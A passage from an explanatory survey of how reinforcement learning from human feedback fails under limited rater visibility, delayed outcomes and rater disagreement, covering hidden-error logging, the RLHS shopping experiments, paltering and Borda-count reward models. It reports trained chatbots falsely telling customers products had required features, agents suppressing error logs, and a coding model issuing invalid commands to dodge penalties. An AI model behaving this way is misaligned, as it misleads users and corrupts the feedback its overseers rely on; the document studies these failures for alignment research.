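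Lang and colleagues confirmed the switch from hiding to honest logging with small simulated agents and a simulated rater. The simulation checks the mathematics but doesn't show how often real raters are this trusting or this suspicious. They note that the gap between apparent and true value would disappear if the rater knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly. In the first case, the trained agent never stops after the drivers, so a silent log always means a hidden failure. A rater who knew this would prefer honest logging. Real raters have to guess the policy, which changes during training.

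### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Developers might try to correct for partial observability by modelling what raters see and believe. Lang and colleagues prove that this works in some cases but cannot work in others, even with perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs and infinitely many comparisons.

A rater's choices reveal only the average value of the events that could have produced a log. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Both versions are actually worth 11. But a rater who thinks them equally likely would make the same choices if the ordinary version were worth 1 and the version with suppressed errors were worth 21, since the average would still be 11. A system that learned those incorrect values would hide errors, and comparing more logs could not correct it.

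In general, developers can take the true values and add any set of changes that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible log. If some such set, other than zero throughout, can also arise from giving each state of the world its own reward, the feedback leaves the true values undetermined. If none can, the feedback determines them up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. (In the paper's notation, the condition is ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}, where B averages values over the rater's beliefs and Γ adds up the rewards of the states in a sequence.)

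Modelling the rater's view led to the best action in three of four small tests where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong one. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback had left the values undetermined. When feedback does determine the values, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But developers would still need to know roughly what the rater believes, and nobody forms beliefs about the complete state of a complex computer system.

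Changing what the rater sees is often simpler. The white lines in the robot video made touching the object look different from hovering in front of it, which no statistical correction to the old labels could have done. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining a few expensive, fully informed ratings with many cheap ones, or letting raters question the model about what it did. Questioning the model requires a way to get truthful answers from it, which was an unsolved problem when they wrote.

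### Must RLHF fail for models abler than their raters?

These results support a broader argument that RLHF cannot work once models surpass the people who rate them:

1. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that raters approve.
2. Abler models do work that raters can't check reliably.
3. On such work, some bad outputs win at least as much approval as good ones.
4. Training finds those bad outputs.
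5. So RLHF will train abler models to look good instead of being good.

The first premise is close to a description of the method. The second is supported partly by the growing length of the tasks that models complete. The evaluator METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, and an update in November 2026 found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who present that update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. At the original pace, a one-hour horizon would grow to eight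 hours within a year. A rater limited to ten minutes, the longer of the two limits in Wen and colleagues' study, would then have the same ten minutes to check work that takes a skilled person eight hours. Because models fail half the tasks at their horizon, the rater couldn't safely assume that the work was good.

Task length is a rough guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Models' time horizons in real work may also be far shorter than METR's measurements suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-based estimates with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times too long at an 80% success rate. If so, the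 gap between the length of models' tasks and the time a rater has is also much smaller.

Long tasks do not always need human raters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Models are weaker on work that people have to judge. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Experts can apparently still tell that a model has fallen short on that kind of work.

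A common reply to the second premise is that judging is easier than doing, so raters can supervise models that outperform them at the task. The backflip supports this. OpenAI calls it "simple to judge but challenging to specify", and a rater could see success in a short clip. Around 900 judgements produced a more elegant flip than a reward function that took two hours to write.

Judging a QuALITY answer can take as long as answering the question. At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, but raters had only three minutes. Even before RLHF, over 40% of their judgements were wrong, although panels of people without a time limit had supplied the correct answers. Programs are hard to check for a different reason. One failed test is enough to reject a program, but approving it means ruling out failures on every possible input, which a few simple tests can't do.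 Judging is easier than doing the task when success is easy to see or a short check can confirm it. Otherwise the rater may have to redo much of the work.

The third premise covers both errors that raters miss and errors that they prefer. In the earlier example, answers with hidden flaws earned the same reward as correct answers, so training could not change the ratio between them, and accuracy would approach 83% as optimisation grew stronger. If the flawed answers earned a reward of 1.2 instead of 1, training at β = 0.1 would make them 60% of all answers. RLHF makes a model worse only if raters prefer some errors to correct answers, as with the confident falsehoods and welcome agreement described in earlier sections.

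Training does not necessarily lead a model to misleading outputs. When Chandna and colleagues gave the model and the reward model the full story, accuracy rose, apparently because giving the right answer was an effective way to earn reward. More capable models may be better at finding persuasive errors, but they are also better at finding correct answers, and no general result shows which effect is stronger.

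The risk depends more on how much of an output's quality raters can verify than on the model's ability, so the argument doesn't prove that RLHF must fail for more capable models. The models that misled Wen and colleagues' raters had 7 billion parameters and chose the right QuALITY answer only about half the time, while people with enough time could answer the same questions well. Conversely, a model far more capable than its raters can learn safely from them where its results are easy to check. Developers can help raters verify more by giving them a better view of the work, more time, or AI critics that point out errors, or, for advice, by waiting to see how it turns out.

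## Ratings given before the outcome is known

A person who rates advice at the end of a conversation can judge how clear and welcome it was, but whether it helps depends on what happens after they act on it. Even a rater who has read the whole conversation has to guess the outcome, and the model's answer can influence that guess.

### What the user expects and what the user gets

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish between the foresight value and the hindsight value of a conversation. Both measure the utility of the user's decision, meaning how well things turn out for the user:

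foresight value = average utility of the decision if the world is as the user now believes

hindsight value = average utility of the same decision in the world as it is

A rating at the end of the conversation depends on the benefit the user expects (the foresight value), so it also rewards answers that merely make the user more optimistic. An answer can raise the hindsight value, which is judged once the outcome is known, only by leading to a better decision.

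The main test is an online shop where a chatbot has the full product details and the customer must ask for them. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first gives a utility of 1 and buying the second gives 0.77.

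In one case, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did. Suppose the claim made the customer 90% sure they had found the cheapest suitable television. The purchase would then have a foresight value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
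|---|---|---|---|
| Two televisions have 8K (false) | Buys one | 0.8 | −1 |
| None has 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

The false answer gets a higher rating than the honest one if the customer rates the service before the television arrives, but a lower rating if the customer rates it afterwards. More confident wording of the false answer might make the customer 99% sure, which would raise the foresight value to 0.98 but leave the hindsight value at −1.

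Training magnifies the difference. If the reference model makes the false claim 20% of the time, the formula for the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives a rate of 55% after training on the foresight values and 3% after training on the hindsight values.

### Simulating the outcome before the rating

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad advice in order to collect their ratings can be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

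1. The chatbot talks to a customer, who can be a person or another language model.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. A world model, which is a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result. For example, the new television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator compares two such conversations, including their outcomes, and chooses the better service.
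5. Developers train the chatbot on these choices with PPO or DPO, as in ordinary RLHF.

The world model can be wrong, but its prompt leaves out the conversation, so the chatbot's wording cannot influence its predictions. Suppose its predictions are wrong for 20% of purchases, at random. Buying an unsuitable television then has an average simulated utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, still worse than the 0 for buying nothing. The errors weaken the training signal, but they would reverse this ranking only if the world model were wrong more than half the time.

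This protection is incomplete because the chatbot still influences what the customer buys, and the simulated result depends on that purchase. If the world model wrongly predicted that every television over $1,500 had 8K resolution, the chatbot could earn reward by steering customers towards expensive televisions. Keeping the conversation out of the prompt prevents the chatbot from creating new errors in the prediction, but training can still teach it to exploit existing ones.

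### Satisfied customers with the wrong products

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each conversation involved three options, each with eight features. For each setting, they collected 11,000 preference examples, using 10,000 for training, and generated 1,200 more scenarios for testing. They trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, served as both evaluator and world model, so even the "RLHF" in this experiment used an AI model's immediate judgements, not people's.

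In the shopping tests, Llama 2 7B had these average scores, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training | Satisfaction rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase has negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought a product that did not meet their requirement. They were almost perfectly satisfied at the time. As training on immediate feedback went on, ratings rose and utility fell, and the same happened for restaurants and courses. Hindsight training made the chatbot only modestly useful, compared with the utility of 0 that a customer would get by ignoring it and buying nothing.

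The result did not depend on a strong world model. When the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes, utility after PPO was 0.12, still far above −0.71.

Hindsight training on shopping alone also seems to have made Llama 3 8B somewhat more truthful outside shopping. Its average score on a set of hallucination tests rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback.

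The same research group later examined what immediate feedback had taught the chatbot. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, varied what the chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted and recorded how often it claimed that the cheapest product had it:

| Information given to the chatbot | Claims before training | Claims after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
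| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common, so the chatbot had information to support 73% of these claims before training and only 39% afterwards. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions about the products still reflected the facts much better than its claims to customers did, so it did not seem to have become more confused about the facts.

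### The study with human customers

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people through Prolific to shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, both trained with DPO. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. After rating the service, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

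| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first ratings would have concluded that the chatbots were equally good. Those ratings also had no significant correlation with utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, so the developer could not have used them to tell which of its conversations had gone well.

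The differences are large, but the 200 participants saw only ten shopping scenarios, with chatbot replies that the researchers had generated in advance. The study is therefore weaker evidence of how the chatbots would perform across a wide range of products than you would expect from the number of participants. Participants also spent about five minutes on it and had no money at stake, so someone who had paid for the wrong television might have given harsher ratings.

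The AI evaluator was also tested on a small sample. In another ten scenarios, the shop it chose always matched the majority choice of 30 people. This is encouraging, but an evaluator that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match the majority in all ten about one time in twenty.

### What simulated hindsight misses

In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one for $770 and another for $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight presented the $950 model as the only one that met the requirement, and the customer bought it.

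The racks do adjust, so the customer has no reason to complain. Utility is 770/950, or 0.81, but the evaluator cannot see the lost $180 because the version used here, called partial hindsight, reveals only limited information about the outcome. Similarly, a customer who buys nothing never learns that a suitable product was available. The researchers also tested "oracle" hindsight, which gives the evaluator full information, but real customers rarely see how their alternatives would have turned out.

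Omissions like this may matter more as models learn to mislead without lying. *Machine Bullshit* also estimated the harm from paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Paltering was associated with a 0.49 drop in utility before training on immediate feedback and a 0.89 drop afterwards. Checking whether the product has one required feature will often miss this kind of deception.

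The shopping experiments are also a fairly easy test of hindsight. A television's resolution is already fixed when the customer asks, so a rater with the specification sheet could have caught the false 8K claim without any simulation. The results of advice about changing careers, however, depend on many later decisions and on events that have not happened yet.

Liang and colleagues prove that with a long enough period of hindsight, an evaluator's choices come as close as desired to those of someone who sees every consequence. The proof discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. After N steps, later consequences can account for at most a share γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in total utility. After 50 steps, this limit is about 0.5% with γ = 0.9 but about 60% with γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weakest for advice whose main effects come late, which also requires the world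 model to predict furthest ahead. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture complex, multi-stage processes.

A related method looks ahead only to the end of the conversation, which is easier to simulate than what happens afterward. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the user for the next few turns after each candidate reply, then rewarded the reply according to how well the task went, how much text the user had to read and write, and how interactive the conversation was. A clarifying question that would look unhelpful by itself can therefore earn a high reward. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an AI assistant, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. The study doesn't show whether the documents later served their purpose.

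### Learning from real outcomes

Makers of programming tools can observe some real outcomes quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor train its model, Composer, on users' responses to its work. They prefer this to simulating users, which they say unavoidably introduces modelling error. Users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and the team can release an updated model about every five hours. In a comparison run on live users, the training increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

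Composer also learned to avoid outcomes that would lower its reward. The team had been discarding examples containing invalid commands, so the model began issuing such commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The team fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward. Using real outcomes prevents a model from earning reward through false predictions, but the model still has an incentive to influence which outcomes developers measure.

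The outcomes of personal advice take longer to appear and are harder to interpret. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in the UK to discuss either a personal matter or their hobbies with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95% returned two to three weeks later, so collecting delayed feedback is feasible. By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed health, careers or relationships said they had followed the advice, but their well-being had improved no more than that of people who had discussed hobbies.

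People who followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who did not, and their well-being improved more. Without the hobby group, these differences would have made the advice look effective, but the same differences appeared between people who did and did not follow advice about hobbies. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to change, or more inclined to report improvement. Developers can learn from a late rating how someone feels about the outcome, but not what would have happened with different advice.

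Effects on mood can also fade. In a month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that AI designed to seek a relationship with users made them feel more positive during conversations than AI designed to avoid one. This benefit shrank with repeated use, and the relationship-seeking AI did not improve users' psychosocial health.

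Turning such findings into a training signal is difficult. If a change to a model improved well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, a trial of that one change would need about 6,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Reward models, by contrast, train on tens of thousands of comparisons between individual responses. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a credit-assignment problem, in which developers cannot tell which response deserves the credit when feedback is late, rare and noisy, so training relies on whatever signal is plentiful. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) adds that evidence about long-term effects usually arrives after a model is developed and rarely influences how developers train the next one.

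Developers also have to decide which later outcome counts. Denton and colleagues point out that recommendation systems moved from maximising clicks to maximising "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, which can reward addictive use. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give weight to long-term satisfaction, but this could also reward addictive use if OpenAI measures satisfaction by continued use.

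Measuring well-being directly avoids this but could be paternalistic, because developers would be training models towards their own idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that developers would train and evaluate on outcomes such as reduced regret and progress towards the user's goals. Users would choose whether the assistant carries out their requests, helps them think problems through or challenges them. The assistant would have to explain its objections, and users could overrule it.

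## When raters disagree about what is good

Two raters can know how a piece of advice turned out and still disagree about whether the outcome was good. Disagreement is real when it remains after raters have been careful, had enough time and seen the same facts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a chatbot user who is struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. Neither group is mistaken, whereas raters who disagree about whether muscle turns into fat could look up the answer.

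People disagree more about values than about quality. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people rated how important various features of a language model were to them, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most people rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness highly, with averages between 86 and 89. Aligning a model with values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

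If 70% of the labels favour one reply, the remaining 30% may come from careless raters or from people who preferred the other one. Developers who treat the whole 30% as noise will train the model to ignore those people's preferences along with the mistakes.

### What one reward model does with two opinions

Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, while 45% rank them B, C, A. Each rater always chooses the response they rank higher.

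| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

A majority of raters prefers A to each of the other responses, but a reward model fitted to these comparisons ranks B first. It scores B 0.53 above A and A 0.99 above C, so it predicts that 63% of raters would choose B over A, when only 45% do. If the reference model generates the three responses equally often, a policy trained at β = 0.1 gives B more than 99% of the time.

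Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. With hidden context, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of comparing any two responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

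Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest possible loss, a small change to any one score no longer helps. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every response y,

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over rivals z = average of P(y preferred to z) over rivals z

The left side is the average win rate that the reward model predicts, and the right side is the actual average. The two are equal, though the predictions for individual contests can still be wrong. For B, the model predicts win rates of 63% against A and 82% against C, while the actual rates are 45% and 100%, and both pairs average 72.5%. Since raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate, the response with the higher average win rate must have the higher score.

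The result also depends on which responses the raters see. Nobody ranks C first, but A would win 55 to 45 if C were left out of the comparisons. If developers draw both responses at random from the model's output, and A and B are equally common there, B comes first only when C makes up more than 10% of the output. Language models often write the same answer in many wordings, so the number of near-copies of C may reflect how the model tends to write more than what people want. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but developers have to decide which responses count as close.

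A common data-cleaning step can change the winner too. Many developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. In the example, A then wins both its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. (Voting theorists call this Copeland's rule.)

Real reward models don't meet the theorem's last condition, because they use the same parameters to score every response. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that, as a result, a linear reward model can score one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

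### Borda, majority rule and average welfare

Every rater ranks B first or second, while 45% rank A last. A developer who wants a chatbot that few people object to therefore has a good reason to choose B, though one who thinks the majority should decide has a good reason to prefer A. Critics of the Borda count complain that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

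Average welfare, meaning the average benefit to users, is another possible standard. It depends on how strongly people feel, which the rankings leave open. Here are two sets of utilities that fit the same rankings:

| Case | Utility of A, B, C to the 55% | Utility of A, B, C to the 45% | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 55% like B almost as much as A | 1, 0.8, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
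| The 55% care mainly about getting A | 1, 0.2, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

Raters who always choose the response they rank higher would produce identical data in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are. Preference learning does recover the order if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. It can fail when some responses divide people more than others.

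Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices removes the information, which barely helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the grant. Keeping it would give higher average welfare. But a system that gives weight to strong feelings also gives power to people with extreme preferences, which they think could be quite dangerous.

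Raters can also manipulate the Borda count. If the 55% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 0.725 to 0.45, and A would come first with 0.55.

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that alignment researchers should use it to decide who gives feedback, what kind of feedback they give and how to combine it. The Borda result is probably the best argument for this position, because it shows that developers are using a voting rule even if they never think about one. They can use the theory to work out what they give up by choosing each standard, though not to determine which standard is right.

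### How much welfare preference learning can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a ratio they call distortion. It is the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the trained policy does achieve, in the worst case over all possible populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, choosing one response over another with probability σ(s × difference in utility). The number s sets how reliably choices follow utility. (The paper calls it β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

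Suppose answer X has a utility of 1 for 20% of users and 0 for the rest, while answer Y has a utility of 0 for that 20% and 0.1 for the other 80%. With s = 5, the smaller group chooses X 99% of the time, and the larger group chooses Y 62% of the time. Each answer therefore wins about half of all comparisons, as it would if every user were indifferent, even though X has an average utility of 0.20 and Y only 0.08.

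Because of cases like this, no method that gets one comparison from each user can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible responses. At s = 5 this is about 2.5, so the best possible guarantee is about 40% of the achievable welfare. For RLHF without a KL limit, Gölz and colleagues prove only that distortion is no worse than the square of this figure, about 6.4. For large s, its worst case is at least about twice as bad as the best possible method's.

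With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in s. Suppose that nearly all comparisons are between one of two responses and a third, which the limit rarely allows the policy to write. The reward model fits these comparisons and may misorder the first two responses, even though only their order matters for the policy. The proof requires the compared responses to differ greatly from what the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the distortion can be as bad when they match.

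An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does achieve the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, without using a single reward score. But it isn't better for every population. In the example with A, B and C, Nash learning would choose A, which gives an average utility of 0.55 in the first row of the table above, while B would give 0.89.

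Asking each rater more questions may help more than changing the algorithm. With only one comparison per rater, developers can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough, given some assumptions about how people's preferences are structured. This approach works only if developers record which rater gave which labels.

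### Who the raters have been

The public version of HH-RLHF, one of the datasets discussed in the section on sycophancy, doesn't include that record. Zhang and colleagues report that its 169,352 comparisons are all in English and come from 115 people. InstructGPT's feedback came from about 40 people.

PRISM was an attempt to collect feedback from more kinds of people. In late 2023, its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the instructions steered many conversations towards values and controversies. They scored up to four competing responses to each opening message. The dataset includes samples from the UK and the US that roughly match each country's census by age, ethnicity and gender.

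The models' rankings depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places when only ratings from Americans were counted, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model dropped seven when only ratings from Asia were counted. Some of this is probably chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave very noisy rankings. But the differences don't come only from people asking about different things, since religious and non-religious participants preferred different responses even when both groups asked whether God exists.

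Kirk and colleagues simulated giving a small group the power to choose one model for everybody. Groups of 10 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the population liked less. A panel of 100 white Americans made a better choice for the US population on average than a representative panel of 100 Americans, but a worse one for people who were not white. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the all-white panel. Even the most popular model, shown beside three others picked at random, was the first choice of US participants only 45% of the time.

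PRISM still over-represents white, Western and educated people, and all its participants spoke English. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found a different limitation, which recruiting more varied raters would not fix. They had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. One was a model's default answer. The researchers chose the other three so that two represented opposite values, such as traditional and secular, and the third balanced them.

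People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, about 85% of the sets contained no traditional answer. Raters who want a traditional answer can't choose one from such a set, so a reward model trained on their choices can't learn that preference.

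To get more varied responses, the researchers asked one model to write four at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Models trained on these sets learned to follow chosen values much better than models trained on responses from 21 different models. GPT-4o both chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied responses let models learn a preference, but not that people would like the trained models.

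Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, so researchers can study how one person's choices relate to each other. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can also study how different people answer the same question.

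### Predicting a range of rewards

If developers know that people disagree, they can train the reward model to say so. Siththaranjan and colleagues have it predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. In one version, each response has a mean score m and a standard deviation d, and

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(d_A² + d_B²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the bell curve. An even split on one pair could still mean either indifference or conflict, but comparisons with other responses help to separate the two. A response with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 beats a rival with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 about 26% of the time. If its own standard deviation were 0.5, it would win only 0.2% of the time.

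They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a dataset where some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained the reward model on all the labels together, without marking which instruction each rater had followed. They then checked how often it scored a harmful response higher than a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

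| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of scores, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution of scores made results worse until the researchers used it cautiously, judging each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted scores. That percentile is low whenever the model predicts even a small chance of a very low score, so this method penalises responses that are helpful by one standard and harmful by the other. The study tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

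This approach gives the most influence to whoever objects most strongly. That seems right when they object that a response would help somebody build a weapon. But if 5% of raters consider any advice about contraception unacceptable, ranking by the 1st percentile could give them something close to a veto. The disagreement in the experiment was between two sets of instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about conflicts between people's own values.

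### Rewards for groups and individuals

Developers could instead give different people different answers. If they knew which group each user belonged to, they could serve A to the 55% and B to the 45%, and everyone would get their first choice.

People belong to many groups at once. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, far too many to train a separate policy for each. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that trains one policy to take a user's memberships into account. With enough data, it gives every group the best guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved possible for the population as a whole. Adding more groups requires few extra comparisons, but smaller groups require more data. A group that makes up 1% of users needs a dataset ten times as large as one that makes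 up 10%.

The experiment with human data used people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning that treated everyone alike. Roughly, that group got 93% of the best average rating any single policy could have given it, up from 78%. Coffee is an easy case because people don't mind if their neighbour gets a different one. Where group membership doesn't predict what people want, the worst-case guarantee can't be improved.

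Only the groups that developers choose to name gain influence. Some proposals go further and train the model to benefit whichever group is worst off, but comparisons can't identify that group because they don't determine the absolute level of anyone's rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, of all the ways to combine people's rewards, only weighted sums (plus a constant) lead to the same best policy for every set of rewards that fits the data. Helping the worst-off group therefore requires further information or an assumption about how one group's rewards compare with another's.

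Reward models can also be fitted to individual users. Few users give enough feedback to train one from scratch, so Halpern and colleagues describe methods that build each user's reward from a few shared components and estimate the weights from a handful of choices. This gives users the most influence over their own rewards, even on questions where they are wrong. If someone believes that muscle turns into fat and prefers answers that agree, their reward model will favour agreement. In the data, this preference looks just like a religious user's preference for answers that reflect their faith. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation could reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see, and they cite calls to limit it. A sensible limit would be to personalise tone and values but not facts, though choices alone don't show which of these a user is responding to.

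Developers who don't want to sort users could train several policies and pick one at random for each conversation, in proportion to how many people favour it. Some conversations would then reflect minority views, but in the example a random user would get their first choice only 50.5% of the time, compared with 55% if the model always gave A.

### Public input into the rules

People can also help write the rules instead of comparing responses. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI model judges responses by a list of written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read and debate the principles but can't see why a crowdworker preferred one response to another.

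Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked members of the public for the principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers collected guidelines through a voting system, selected some based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand, and trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that the model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

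The process gives influence to the participants and to the researchers who merge and reword what they wrote. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that it is a kind of majority rule. A group that makes up a fifth of the participants could lose every vote, including the ones it cares about most. Popular principles can also conflict. Nearly everyone might vote for both honesty and kindness, but somebody would still have to judge what a chatbot should tell a person who has written a bad novel. *C3AI* adds that researchers had not yet examined how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

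For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. It reports that people largely agreed with the document and that it adopted changes where they didn't. Participants had less power than they would in a vote, because OpenAI wrote the draft and decided which changes to make. The sample is also small for the purpose, since a minority that makes up 1% of the world's population would have had about ten people in it.

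Anthropic gave specialists a large role in its more recent constitution. In January 2026, the company said it would train its model Claude on an 84-page document. *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'* (Sibarium, 2026) profiles the ethicists shaping Claude's moral outlook. Specialists can work through conflicts between principles that a vote would leave unresolved. But these specialists work for the company, and users who disagree with them have no vote.

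## Changing the question and the screen

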